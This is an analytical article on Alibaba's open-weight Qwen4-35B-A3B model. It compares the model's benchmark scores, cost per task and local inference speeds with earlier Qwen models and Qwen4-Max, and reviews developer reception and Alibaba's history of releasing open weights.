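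Artificial Analysis tested the small model at "xhigh", its highest reasoning effort. Reasoning effort controls how much text the model writes to itself before it acts or answers. Unsloth says the default is one level lower, so users who don't change it may get weaker results than Artificial Analysis did. Qwen recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning on agentic tasks. At 100 tokens a second, using all of them would take about 44 minutes. Lower effort doesn't always save time, because the model may fail more often and have to try again.

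Alongside the score, Artificial Analysis publishes the cost per task. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 35B A3B* defines this as a weighted average in US dollars:

$$C = \sum_i w_i c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the average cost of a task in benchmark $i$, and $w_i$ is that benchmark's weight. The weights add up to 1. Suppose an index had two equally weighted benchmarks, one with coding tasks at $1.00 each and one with short questions at $0.10 each. The cost per task would be $0.55, although no task cost exactly that amount. A developer who needs only one kind of task may pay far more or far less than the average.

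The actual figure for Qwen4-35B-A3B is also $0.55. Schock gives $3.53 for Qwen3.8-27B, which is 6.4 times as much for a lower score. This is probably partly because the older model is dense and the new one is a mixture of experts. Alibaba says Qwen4 models also need fewer turns and think more briefly in each one. The cost per task doesn't show how much each difference contributes.

Inkling 2 Mini, released two weeks before Qwen4-35B-A3B, already offered most of this saving. It cost $0.59 per task, only four cents more than the Qwen model, so Qwen4-35B-A3B's main advantage over it is a higher score.

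Even $0.55 per task is a lot for a model whose tokens are so cheap. 智东西 reports a Chinese API price of 2.4 yuan per million output tokens, which Faisal's report did not yet have. At that price, $0.55 would buy about 1.5 million output tokens. The actual output per task must be lower, because the cost also includes input tokens, and in an agentic task the model rereads much of the same material at every step. Artificial Analysis may also have used a different price, but the tasks are clearly long on average. People who run the model at home don't pay per token, but at 100 tokens a second they would wait almost three hours per million output tokens.

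### The gap between the open and the closed model

Among the benchmarks with scores for both Qwen4 models on the same version, DeepSWE v1.1 gives the clearest comparison. Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 and Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 61.8, a difference of 13.9 points. If the benchmark has at least about 90 tasks, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The small model solved 82% as many tasks as Max, a strong result given the difference in size.

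The difference looks larger in the failure rates, which were 38.2% for the open model and 24.3% for Max. A developer who switched from Max to the open model would have to deal with 57% more failed attempts. If each failure takes an engineer an hour, that time can easily cost more than the switch saves on tokens.

Both DeepSWE scores come from Alibaba, which published them in separate tables. The version number determines the tasks, but the harness, turn limit and reasoning effort could have differed between the two scores.

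The gap is wider on the Intelligence Index, where Max scores 43 and the small model scores 25. Both scores date from after the change to version 5. The 18-point difference is more than three times the small model's lead over Qwen3.8-27B, and the small model reaches 58% of Max's score, compared with 82% on DeepSWE. One likely reason is that DeepSWE is among the small model's best tests, while the index also includes tasks that suit it less. The small model can score low on difficult agentic work, as it did with 16.1 on FrontierCode and 21.2 on Terminal-Bench. The index is the better guide for someone choosing a model for many kinds of task, because an outside firm chose and ran the tests.

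The two models' Terminal-Bench scores can't be compared directly, because Max scored 48.5 on version 4.0 and the small model scored 21.2 on version 4.1. A new version can have different tasks, stricter checks or shorter time limits, so some of the 27-point difference may come from the test itself. Compared with models tested on the same version, Max was well behind Opus and the small model was behind Flash-Next. Each had been level with that same rival on DeepSWE. This pattern may reflect the training that the Qwen4 models share, although two comparisons are too few to be sure.

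Outside testers could supply the missing comparison by running both models on the same version of Terminal-Bench with the same harness. Qwen's Hugging Face page for the small model has a ready-made prompt for having a coding agent run a benchmark and save the result for every example. Others could use those records to see which tasks the model failed and check whether the scoring was fair.

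## Comparison with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

Qwen4-35B-A3B is the third Qwen model with about 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Alibaba released Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in February 2026 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in April. The new model is almost certainly better than both at coding and other agentic work, and it would probably score about twice as high on a broad index. The factor of two is rough because Alibaba left both predecessors out of its published comparison and testers have since replaced most of the older tests.

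### The two earlier models

| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen4-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 24 February 2026 | 16 April 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Native context window | 262,144 tokens | 262,144 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
| Three layers in four | Gated DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet |
| Every fourth layer | full attention | full attention | sparse attention |
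| Residual stream | single | single | four branches |
| N-gram table | none | none | about 20 billion parameters |

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B came out alongside two other mid-size models, a dense one with 27 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 122 billion. *Qwen3.5 Medium Models* (Marie, 2026) attributes their high throughput and small cache to Gated DeltaNet. The models were also meant to match much larger ones. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the 35B model scored 85.3 and the older Qwen3-235B scored 84.4, according to the model-card figures in logdew's *Qwen 3.5 Medium Series*.

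Alibaba had a more practical aim for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, writing in the model card that it "prioritizes stability and real-world utility" and drew on user feedback (Qwen, 2026). The new version added thinking preservation, which NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* lists among the main features. The model can keep its reasoning from earlier turns, so it doesn't have to redo it. Users could also extend the context window to about a million tokens with YaRN, a method that adjusts how a model encodes the positions of tokens. Qwen4 accepts that length without the adjustment.

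Alibaba used the same basic architecture, a combination of Gated DeltaNet and gated attention, from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8 (LMSYS, 2026), so Qwen3.6's gains over Qwen3.5 came mainly from training. With Qwen4, Alibaba changed both the architecture and the training, so a higher score doesn't show how much the new architecture contributed.

### Coding and tool-use scores from April

Alibaba tested the two earlier models side by side when it launched Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Alibaba Cloud published these scores, along with those of the dense Qwen3.5-27B:

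| Test | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.0 | 73.4 | 75.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 60.3 | 67.2 | 69.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 44.6 | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.5 | 51.5 | 41.6 |
| Claw-Eval, average | 65.4 | 68.7 | 64.3 |
| Claw-Eval, Pass^3 | 51.0 | 50.0 | 46.2 |

SWE-bench gives a model a real code project and a problem its developers once had to fix, then checks the model's solution with automated tests. The Verified version has 500 Python tasks that engineers reviewed by hand, Multilingual covers other programming languages, and Pro has longer and harder tasks. None of the three requires a particular harness, but Alibaba published both models' results in one table and presumably used the same settings for each.

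The 3.4-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is only about 1.2 standard errors. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so the 11-point gain there is about 1.5 standard errors. Neither result would be convincing alone, but all four coding scores rose, so Qwen3.6 was probably the better coding model.

There is less evidence that Qwen3.6 was more stable than Qwen3.5. On Claw-Eval, which tests longer jobs with tools, its average score rose by 3.3 points, but its Pass^3 score fell by one point. Pass^3 measures reliability as the share of tasks that a model completes in all three attempts.

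Qwen3.6's scores on other tool-use tests differ widely. It scored 95.3% on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, according to Artificial Analysis results republished in LLMBase's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B (Reasoning)*. On MCPMark, where a model has to operate external software through a standard interface, it scored only 37.0, according to AI/ML API, a company that sells access to models.

### Why the old scores can't be set beside the new ones

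Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 51.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 21.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.1. Version 4.1 is much harder than 2.0, so the lower score does not mean that Qwen4-35B-A3B is the weaker model.

Testers replace a benchmark when it no longer separates the models. Once a small model scores 95% on τ²-Bench, better models have only five points left to gain. Solutions to public tasks can also end up in training data. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists τ²-Bench, Terminal-Bench 2.1, SciCode and LiveCodeBench as legacy evaluations. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the Intelligence Index on 27 October, 60% of it used private tasks or unpublished answers.

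The standard for success in coding has changed too. A solution succeeds on SWE-bench if it passes the tests. FrontierCode 2.0, part of the new index, measures whether a project's maintainer would accept the change, and a maintainer could reject clumsy code even if it passes every test.

These revisions have lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's index score sharply, although its weights are the same as in April:

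| Period and index version | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen4-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, version 4 | – | 43.5 | – | – |
| July and August, version 4.1 | 30 | 31.6 | 52 | – |
| September and October, version 4.3 | 19 (estimate) | 18.2 | – | – |
| Since 27 October, version 5 | – | – | 20 | 25 |

Qwen3.6's 43.5 comes from Design for Online's *Qwen* (2026), its 31.6 from LLMBase, and its 18.2 from Doubleword's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*. Only Doubleword names the version, so the dates are the main evidence for the other two. The asterisk on Qwen3.5's 19 in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning) vs. Qwen3.5 27B (Reasoning)* probably marks an estimate.

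Alibaba did not run its two older models on the 12 new tests, which would have allowed a direct comparison. It compared Qwen4 with Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Inkling 2 Mini instead. That choice is reasonable because customers would now be more likely to consider those models than one from April. The three models are also stronger than the two older ones, so they made the comparison harder for Qwen4.

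### The tests that Alibaba used for both generations

NL2Repo, the library-writing benchmark, is the only one with known Alibaba scores for both Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen4-35B-A3B. The older model passed an average of 29.4% of the tests, according to *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*, a summary of Alibaba's launch post. The newer model passed 51.7%, about 1.8 times as many.

This is the most direct evidence of progress, because it needs no conversion between scales. A gain that large is unlikely to be luck, but Alibaba may not have run the two tests the same way. In April it used Claude Code with up to 900 turns, and the settings for the December score are not known. Even if Alibaba used Claude Code again, Anthropic may have improved the tool by December, which could raise a model's score without any change to the model. The result is evidence of a large improvement in this kind of programming, but it is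 little evidence about office work or science.

The science test GPQA may offer a second comparison. LLMBase lists a score of 84.1% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and Alibaba included GPQA in its chart for the new model, but news reports mention only that Qwen4 scored below Flash-Next on it. Because the older model already answered most of the questions correctly, GPQA couldn't show a gain as large as NL2Repo's.

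### Outside tests on a common scale

Artificial Analysis has tested all three models but has not published scores for all of them under the same version of its Intelligence Index. Its *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B* lists a score of 20 for Qwen3.8-27B and none for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 scored almost the same on the older versions of the index. Qwen3.6 led by 1.6 points in summer and trailed by about one point in autumn. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, Qwen3.5 scored 21% and Qwen3.6 scored 20.2%. These results show much less progress than Alibaba's coding results suggest. The most likely explanation is that Alibaba mostly improved the model's agentic coding, which was only one part of the index.

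In October, Artificial Analysis also introduced the Progress Index, which is meant to follow models over time on one continuous scale. Artificial Analysis' *소형 오픈 웨이트 AI 모델 비교(4B~40B)* describes it as an estimate based on item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. In its simplest form, the chance that model $m$ solves task $i$ is

$$P_{m,i} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-d_i)}}$$

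where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $d_i$ is the task's difficulty. If some models have taken both an old and a new test, their results show how much harder the new one is. The method can then place models on one scale even if they have no tests in common.

On this scale, Qwen4-35B-A3B and Inkling 2 Mini both score 300 and Nanbeige4.3-33B scores 299, followed by Qwen3.8-27B, according to Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*. Qwen4-35B-A3B leads Inkling 2 Mini and Nanbeige4.3-33B by five points on the Intelligence Index, but it has almost no lead here, which is a reason not to make too much of the five points.

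Progress Index scores for the two predecessors would give the best comparison, but none have been published. A ranking gives a rough upper limit for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. K2 Horizon, an open model with 36 billion parameters, scores 275 on the Progress Index. Artificial Analysis' *小規模オープンウェイトAIモデルの比較(4B~40B)* ranked it behind only Qwen3.8-27B among small open models on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, and therefore ahead of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. If the order is the same on the Progress Index, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scores below 275 and Qwen4-35B-A3B leads it by more than 25 points.

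The research organisation Epoch AI has its own capabilities index, on which the best model scores 173. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* gives a score of 144 for the version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that Alibaba hosts. A score for Qwen4-35B-A3B on this index would provide a check from a second tester.

### A chain through Qwen3.8-27B

Qwen3.8-27B has a score on both the summer index and version 5, so it can serve as a link between the generations. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* gives 52 for Qwen3.8-27B and 30 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Suppose that the ratio between the two would be the same on version 5. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score there would be

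$$20 \times \frac{30}{52} \approx 11.5$$

Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 25, or 2.2 times as much. The same calculation with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's 31.6 gives 12.2 on version 5, about half the new model's score.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the ratios between scores stay the same. If the difference in points stayed the same instead, Qwen3.5 would also be 22 points below Qwen3.8-27B on version 5, and its score would be −2. That score is clearly wrong, but ruling it out doesn't prove that ratios are stable. Between summer and autumn, the ratio of Qwen3.5's score to Qwen3.6's rose from 0.95 to about 1.04, which put Qwen3.5 ahead.

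The two versions of the index also have no test in common. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* lists the nine tests behind the score of 52. By version 5, Artificial Analysis had removed five and revised the other four. The chain therefore compares Qwen3.5 with Qwen3.8-27B on one set of skills and Qwen3.8-27B with Qwen4 on another.

The choice of link matters most if Qwen3.8-27B's training prepared it unusually well for the older tests. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called it "a truly astonishing model" because it was one point behind models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. It may have deserved its 52, but if 45 would have been a fairer score, Qwen3.5's estimated score on version 5 becomes 13.3, and the new model's advantage shrinks from 2.2 to 1.9 times.

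Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's real score could also be lower than the chain predicts. The model solved only 1% of the tasks in CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, and it may solve none of the harder selection used in version 5.

The models' ranking is much more certain than the factor of two. Qwen3.8-27B scored far above both predecessors on the older index, and Qwen4-35B-A3B beat Qwen3.8-27B on version 5 and on ten of Alibaba's 12 tests. If the new model were no better than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, at least one of these clear results would have to be badly misleading.

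Comparisons with the dense 27B models support the same conclusion and need no conversion. In April, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B trailed Qwen3.6-27B by about four points on each SWE-bench test, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B*. Even the older Qwen3.5-27B ranked above it in Artificial Analysis' *Comparación de modelos de IA pequeños con pesos abiertos (4B-40B)*, which used version 4.1. Qwen4-35B-A3B is five points ahead of Qwen3.6-27B. Alibaba has not yet released a dense Qwen4 of that size, so it is too early to say whether the mixture-of-experts model has caught up with the dense model of its own generation.

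### Size, memory and speed

Qwen4-35B-A3B is the same size as its predecessors except for its n-gram table. With the table, it has about 57 billion parameters and takes up 106 gibibytes at 16 bits. That is 58% more than the 36.0 billion parameters and 67 gibibytes of teutonic's *qwen3.6-35b-a3b-genesis*, a copy of the Qwen3.6 weights.

On a single graphics card, the models need nearly the same amount of the card's memory, because the table can stay in ordinary memory or on a disk. For judging how well Alibaba uses a given number of parameters, 57 billion is the fairer figure, and part of the gain may come from the model being larger. Qwen's own experiments suggest that the table helps, but nobody has published scores for Qwen4-35B-A3B without it.

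Qwen4-35B-A3B's key-value cache is no smaller than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's, because both models have ten attention layers. If Qwen4 also keeps Qwen3.6's head sizes, each model's cache takes about 5.4 gigabytes for 262,144 tokens.

The new model's advantage in speed should appear only with long texts. For each new token, the machine has to read the active weights and whatever the attention layers need from the cache. The following estimate assumes 16-bit numbers and unchanged head sizes:

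| Gigabytes read for each new token | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen4-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Active weights | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Cache, after 262,144 tokens | 5.4 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **11.3** | **6.8** |

With a short text, the new model has to read about 12% more than the older one, mostly because of the gated residual. The two read the same amount at roughly 40,000 tokens, and at the older model's full native context, the new model reads 40% less. Developers can expect faster answers from the new architecture when they give it a large code project, but not when they mostly ask short questions.

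Published speeds can't confirm this, because testers measured them under different conditions. Artificial Analysis recorded 149 tokens a second for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Its *Qwen3.6 35B A3B (Reasoning)* gives 131 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B through Alibaba's API, where many customers share the machines. For Qwen4-35B-A3B, oaoage reports about 330 tokens a second for a single request on one Nvidia H200 data-centre card with multi-token prediction on. With 64 requests at once, the same card produced about 2,660 tokens a second in total, or about 42 per request.

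The cost per task rose slightly, from $0.48 for Qwen3.6 in October to $0.55 for Qwen4, but the tasks changed in between and the price of tokens fell. Artificial Analysis's average price per million tokens, based on a typical mix of cached input, new input and output, was $0.56 for Qwen3.6 and is $0.05 for Qwen4. At those prices, the cost per task corresponds to about 0.9 million tokens for Qwen3.6 and 11 million for Qwen4.

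The tasks in version 5 appear to be much longer, so this doesn't mean that the new model needs 13 times as many tokens for the same work. Qwen3.8-27B at low reasoning effort cost $0.26 per task on the summer index and $1.91 on version 5. Qwen3.6 already used 160 million output tokens on the whole October index, compared with a median of 82 million for similar models. To check Alibaba's claim of greater efficiency, a tester would have to run the old and new 35B-A3B models on the same tasks and count the tokens.

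## How developers received the two models

Developers had Qwen4-35B-A3B running on their own computers within a day of its release, and much of what they published was about speed. On a graphics card from 2020, the 4-bit model generates more than 120 tokens a second, far faster than anyone can read. Nobody outside Alibaba can test Qwen4-Max this way, because any speed a customer measures also depends on Alibaba's servers.

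### Speeds on users' own hardware

智东西 collected three results from X on release day. One developer ran Unsloth's 4-bit version at 123.3 tokens a second on a single Nvidia RTX 3090. With a second card, an RTX 5060 Ti, it still ran at 84.8 tokens a second with 200,000 tokens of context. The developer probably added the card for its memory, since the 4-bit model nearly fills a 3090 and that much context should need about four gigabytes of cache. Another developer got 79.5 tokens a second from two V100s, a data-centre card from 2017, and called the speed absurd. The article shows screenshots of the posts without naming the developers.

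Mark Bartlett's test for InsiderLLM supports the 3090 figure. He got 126.6 tokens a second from an RTX 3090 and 33.7 from an RTX 3060 with half the memory. He wrote down 12 predictions before the test and reports that eight held and four failed.

The website RigBase collects speeds from home computers and links to where each was published. Its *2x RTX 3090* (2026) gives results from a developer called Tech2wild, its *DGX Spark* (2026) covers a test by Mia's AI Lab on Nvidia's small desktop computer, and its *Mac and MacBook local AI* (2026) lists uploads from Mac owners. On a Taiwanese forum, chingyen (2026) reported tests of two professional cards in *繁體中文跑 Qwen4，MTP 別照官方設 3*. The H200 figure comes from Hugging Face's launch post, as reported by oaoage.

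| Hardware | Source | Weights and settings | Tokens a second, one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 智东西, from X | 4-bit | 123.3 |
| RTX 3090 | InsiderLLM | 4-bit | 126.6 |
| RTX 3090 and RTX 5060 Ti | 智东西, from X | 4-bit, 200,000 tokens of context | 84.8 |
| RTX 3060, 12 GB | InsiderLLM | 4-bit, partly in ordinary memory | 33.7 |
| Two V100s | 智东西, from X | not given | 79.5 |
| Two RTX 3090s | RigBase, from Tech2wild | 4-bit experts, multi-token prediction | 163.8 for prose, 187.1 for code |
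| L40S, 48 GB | chingyen | 8-bit | 95.7 |
| RTX PRO 6000, 96 GB | chingyen | 8-bit | 167.8 |
| DGX Spark | RigBase, from Mia's AI Lab | 8-bit, separate draft model | 79.4 |
| H200 | oaoage, from Hugging Face | multi-token prediction | about 330 |
| Mac with M5 Max, 64 GB | RigBase, from a user upload | 4-bit, multi-token prediction | 166.8 |

The table gives a range of speeds that users can expect, but the settings differ too much to rank the hardware by it. For example, chingyen's RTX PRO 6000 produced up to 3,028 tokens a second in total with 64 requests at once, more than Hugging Face got from an H200, even though the H200 has far faster memory.

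People who switch from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lose speed on short texts. Bartlett's 3090 ran the older model at 173.2 tokens a second and the new one at only 73% of that speed. The time per token rose by 37%, from 5.8 to 7.9 milliseconds, although the new model should have to read only about 12% more data for each token. Some of the remaining slowdown probably comes from the software, which programmers have had much longer to tune for the older design.

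The new architecture does better with long texts. After a million-token prompt, chingyen's RTX PRO 6000 generated 164.8 tokens a second, almost as many as the 167.8 it generated with short prompts. Processing the long prompt took 58.2 seconds, but a follow-up question about the same text took only 0.67 seconds because the server had kept the cache.

In chingyen's test, the model also found a line hidden in Python code at every length from 8,000 to a million tokens. Tech2wild's version passed a similar test at 420,000 tokens in all three attempts. But finding one odd line is much easier than finding one of eight similar items, and the preview model was already unreliable at that harder task at 512,000 tokens.

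Speeds on Macs range from the 166.8 tokens a second in the table to 4.4 on an M3 with 24 gigabytes of memory. An M1 Max, a chip from 2021, reached 78.3. At 4.4 tokens a second, the model writes more slowly than most people read, and 5,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer would take 19 minutes. Bartlett's 3090 would need about 40 seconds for the same reasoning. 智东西 suggests that M4 Macs with 24 gigabytes can also run the model, though the M3 result shows that it may load on such a machine and still be too slow to use.

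### When guessing ahead saves time

Multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts several tokens ahead, raised its speed from 118.6 to 172.5 tokens a second in one set of tests by Tech2wild. Hugging Face measured a 22% gain on an Apple M5, according to oaoage. Bartlett, using different software, got only 82 to 98% of the normal speed.

The benefit depends on how predictable the text is. Suppose the model makes $k$ guesses and each has the same chance $p$ of being right. Since a wrong guess also discards the ones after it, a run produces on average

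$$1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^k$$

tokens. With three guesses, chingyen got about 1.9 tokens per run from Chinese prose and 2.8 from code, which correspond to values of $p$ of about 51% and 77%. The third guess therefore survives about 13% of the time in prose and 45% in code.

Each run also takes longer. On the RTX PRO 6000, using three guesses generated Chinese prose only 3% faster, although each run produced 1.9 times as many tokens, so a run must have taken about 1.8 times as long as usual. One likely reason is that different tokens need different experts, so the card must read more weights to check them all. The official example for vLLM, a program for serving models, uses three guesses, but chingyen recommends one for prose and two or three for code.

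Guessing also uses memory. On the 48-gigabyte L40S, three guesses cut the cache space from about 252,000 tokens to 60,000. With eight requests at once, the card's total output fell from 451 tokens a second to 211. A company that shares such a card among its staff should probably leave the feature off, as chingyen advises. The post's results come from one run per setting, and it promotes the firm that rented out the machines, but anyone can repeat the tests with the published scripts.

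Tech2wild's fastest result came from a separate draft model by RadixArk that guesses seven tokens at a time. It raised the speed on code to 329.4 tokens a second, but prose was about 5% slower than with Qwen's own module guessing one token at a time. The method also needs Tech2wild's changes to vLLM, and RigBase notes that RadixArk published the draft model without a licence, which is a problem for companies.

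### Software support and early faults

Many of the usual programs for open models supported Qwen4 from the first day. らぼまる's *Qwen4-35B-A3B、Hugging Faceに公開 MoEで高速推論* (2026) quotes the model card's list, which includes llama.cpp and Ollama for ordinary computers and MLX-VLM for Macs. vLLM and SGLang, which serve many users at once, also support it. Some developers had early access, including Unsloth, which thanks Qwen for it in its guide. Companies can run the model through Amazon's and Google's clouds or on Dell hardware, according to oaoage.

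Qwen4-35B-A3B was easier to set up in some programs than in others. llama.cpp could download and start a quantized version with one command. vLLM and SGLang needed special builds, which Hugging Face's launch post calls "dedicated qwen4 images" (quoted in らぼまる, *Qwen4-35B-A3B、Hugging Faceに公開 マルチモーダルMoE*, 2026). chingyen found that vLLM 0.34.0 didn't recognise the model, and had to install a nightly build, an automatic build of the latest unfinished code.

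Early users reported these problems:

| Problem | Reported by | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A request to turn off reasoning fails with an error if it contradicts the server's default | Unsloth, on three machines | Use the main reasoning setting |
| The RTX PRO 6000 rejects a 4-bit cache | chingyen | Use an 8-bit cache |
| vLLM's nightly build fails at first start if Python's development files are missing | chingyen | Install the files |
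| The model runs about 60 times slower with the n-gram table on the graphics card | InsiderLLM, with a 1-bit version | Keep the table in ordinary memory or on disk |
| A computer with 32 GB of memory slows down with the table in memory | InsiderLLM | Read the table from disk |

The n-gram problem is easy to avoid, because llama.cpp reads the table from disk by default. On Bartlett's 3090, the model wrote only 2% more slowly this way than with the table in memory, though it read prompts 22% more slowly. These measurements support Alibaba's claim that the table doesn't need to be in the graphics card's memory.

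The reported faults are typical of software that has just added support for a new architecture, and none seems to come from the weights. People who use a ready-made desktop program may never see most of these faults. Anyone who plans to run the model on a company server should allow time for testing or wait for a regular vLLM release.

### Hands-on trials

Early opinions of Qwen4-35B-A3B were favourable, with some reservations. 智东西 reports that a developer on X used it to build a pixel-style 3D scene of a tree and found it clearly better at this than Inkling 2 Mini. Unsloth called it the strongest model of its size. The index scores support this claim, but Unsloth benefits when people want to run new models at home.

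智东西 tried two visual coding tasks of its own. It first asked the model for a web page with a 3D animation of a pelican riding a bicycle, a popular informal test. The model wrote complete code and the background had convincing depth, but the pelican and the bicycle looked like flat drawings.

For the other task, the outlet uploaded a news photograph of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, surrounded by reporters at a hearing, and asked for an animated GIF. The model can't produce GIF files, so it wrote a web animation instead. The animation reproduced the basic scene, with Huang in the centre and a crowd of journalists and cameras around him, but it greatly simplified the people and equipment.

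Alibaba says it gave Qwen4 extra training in visual programming, including web pages, 3D modelling and games. The two trials suggest that the small model can plan a scene and write working code for it, but doesn't draw the details well. They are weak evidence of whether it can repair a large program or finish a day's office work, and two prompts are too few to show how well it usually does even on animations.

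Tech2wild checked something more specific: whether compression had damaged the model. The test compared a version with 4-bit experts with Qwen's official 8-bit version on six texts, using the average error

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower $L$ is better. The smaller version scored 0.979 and the official one 0.987, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 37.6% and 37.3%.

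That is practically a tie, so the compression did no visible harm on these texts. But the two versions' most likely next token differed about once in 14 times, so they will often write different answers. A small difference may not matter in a chat, but it could change the course of a long agentic task. Running both versions on a test such as DeepSWE would show whether it does.

### Reactions to the split

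智东西 reports that many developers were hoping for a Qwen4-27B even before Qwen4-Max launched. Qwen3.8-27B had been so popular that some called it the king of its size. Alibaba instead released the open Qwen4-35B-A3B first, a mixture-of-experts model that these developers could run at home.

The appeal of the 27B size was already clear in August, in garo-pro's Hacker News thread *Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next releasing tomorrow (125B a6B)*. The commenter SwellJoe wrote that no model had yet beaten Qwen 27B or Google's Gemma 31B for local use, and that both "run comfortably in 64GB with big context". SwellJoe owned two 32 GB graphics cards and a Strix Halo, a computer with more memory but a slower connection to it.

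On the slower machine, a mixture of experts has a large advantage. Another commenter, jubilanti, gave the Strix Halo's memory speed as 256 gigabytes a second. At 4 bits, a dense 27B model must read 13.5 gigabytes for every token, so it can't generate more than 19 tokens a second without speculative decoding. Qwen4-35B-A3B reads about 1.65 gigabytes, so its limit is 155 tokens a second. Real speeds are lower, but the difference is large enough to decide which model is pleasant to use. Someone with two fast graphics cards may still prefer a dense model if it gives better answers.

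The posts on X that 智东西 chose were enthusiastic. One person planned to download the model first thing in the morning, and another called it the Christmas present they wanted most. Faisal says the release answered a question the open-source community had been asking since Max launched without weights. This suggests that some developers had worried Qwen4 would stay closed and were relieved by the small model.

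These reactions don't show how many developers minded that Max stayed closed. People who post about running models at home are naturally pleased to get one that fits their computers. Few of them could have run Max even if Alibaba had released its weights, and the cloud companies that could have run it are less likely to complain online.

### Likes and derived models

By 4 December, Qwen's Hugging Face page for the open model had about 2,440 likes and 46 discussion threads, which is a lot of attention for a new release. A copy of Unsloth's *Qwen4-35B-A3B-GGUF* page from the same day showed only 15 likes and one discussion, although Bartlett and the developer on X both used its compressed files. Likes are a poor guide to which files people run, since a like takes one click and doesn't require a download.

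The number of working set-ups is better evidence of use. By 4 December, RigBase had listed 29 Mac set-ups with measured speeds for Qwen4-35B-A3B. Their owners had at least downloaded the model and run it, although most were probably enthusiasts who try every new release.

Other developers had also begun to publish versions of Qwen4-35B-A3B. Besides Unsloth's files for ordinary computers and Macs, ggml-org had published a version for llama.cpp, Tech2wild a version with 4-bit experts, and RadixArk a draft model. All of these make the model smaller, faster or easier to run. Versions fine-tuned for a particular job take longer to make and would be stronger evidence that developers are building on the model and not just trying it out.

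## Which Chinese flagship models have open weights

Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed, as it did every earlier Max model except Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights it had released three months before. Moonshot AI has released the weights of its last two flagships, each time after selling access for at least ten days. Zhipu and MiniMax launched new flagships shortly after Qwen4-Max and say they will release the weights later. Licences for the largest models have also become stricter, so a cloud company may not be allowed to sell access to a model that anyone can download.

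### Alibaba's Max models from 2024 to 2026

Alibaba has long developed two lines of Qwen models, one with public weights and a larger one, Max, without them. 腾讯科技's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* traces this split to 2024, when the Qwen team distinguished its large open model, Qwen-72B, from its large closed ones.

| Model | Launched | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max-0428 | 2024 | closed |
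| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | closed |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2026 | closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | open from 12 August, for text only |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | closed |

The entry for Qwen3.7-Max is an inference from the model card for the open Qwen3.8 model. Qwen describes Qwen3.8 there as the first Max-class model to be released openly, so all earlier Max versions must have been closed at that point.

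Alibaba said in July, when it previewed Qwen3.8, that it would open the 2.4-trillion-parameter model, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). 于's *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布* (2026) reports that the company repeated the promise at the launch on 3 August. ModelScope announced the weights late on 12 August, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026).

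The open version, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, handles only text, can't answer without reasoning first, and has a native context window of 262,144 tokens. Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba sells through its API, can also read images, answer without reasoning and use built-in tools, and it accepts a million tokens by default. 腾讯科技 describes this division as common. MiniMax similarly held back some of the components that most affect the quality of its video model H3, keeping them in its own cloud.

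Stan's contrast between Qwen4-Max and earlier Qwen flagships holds only if "flagship" includes the top models of Alibaba's open line. Alibaba repeatedly released those models, and 腾讯科技 also calls them flagships.

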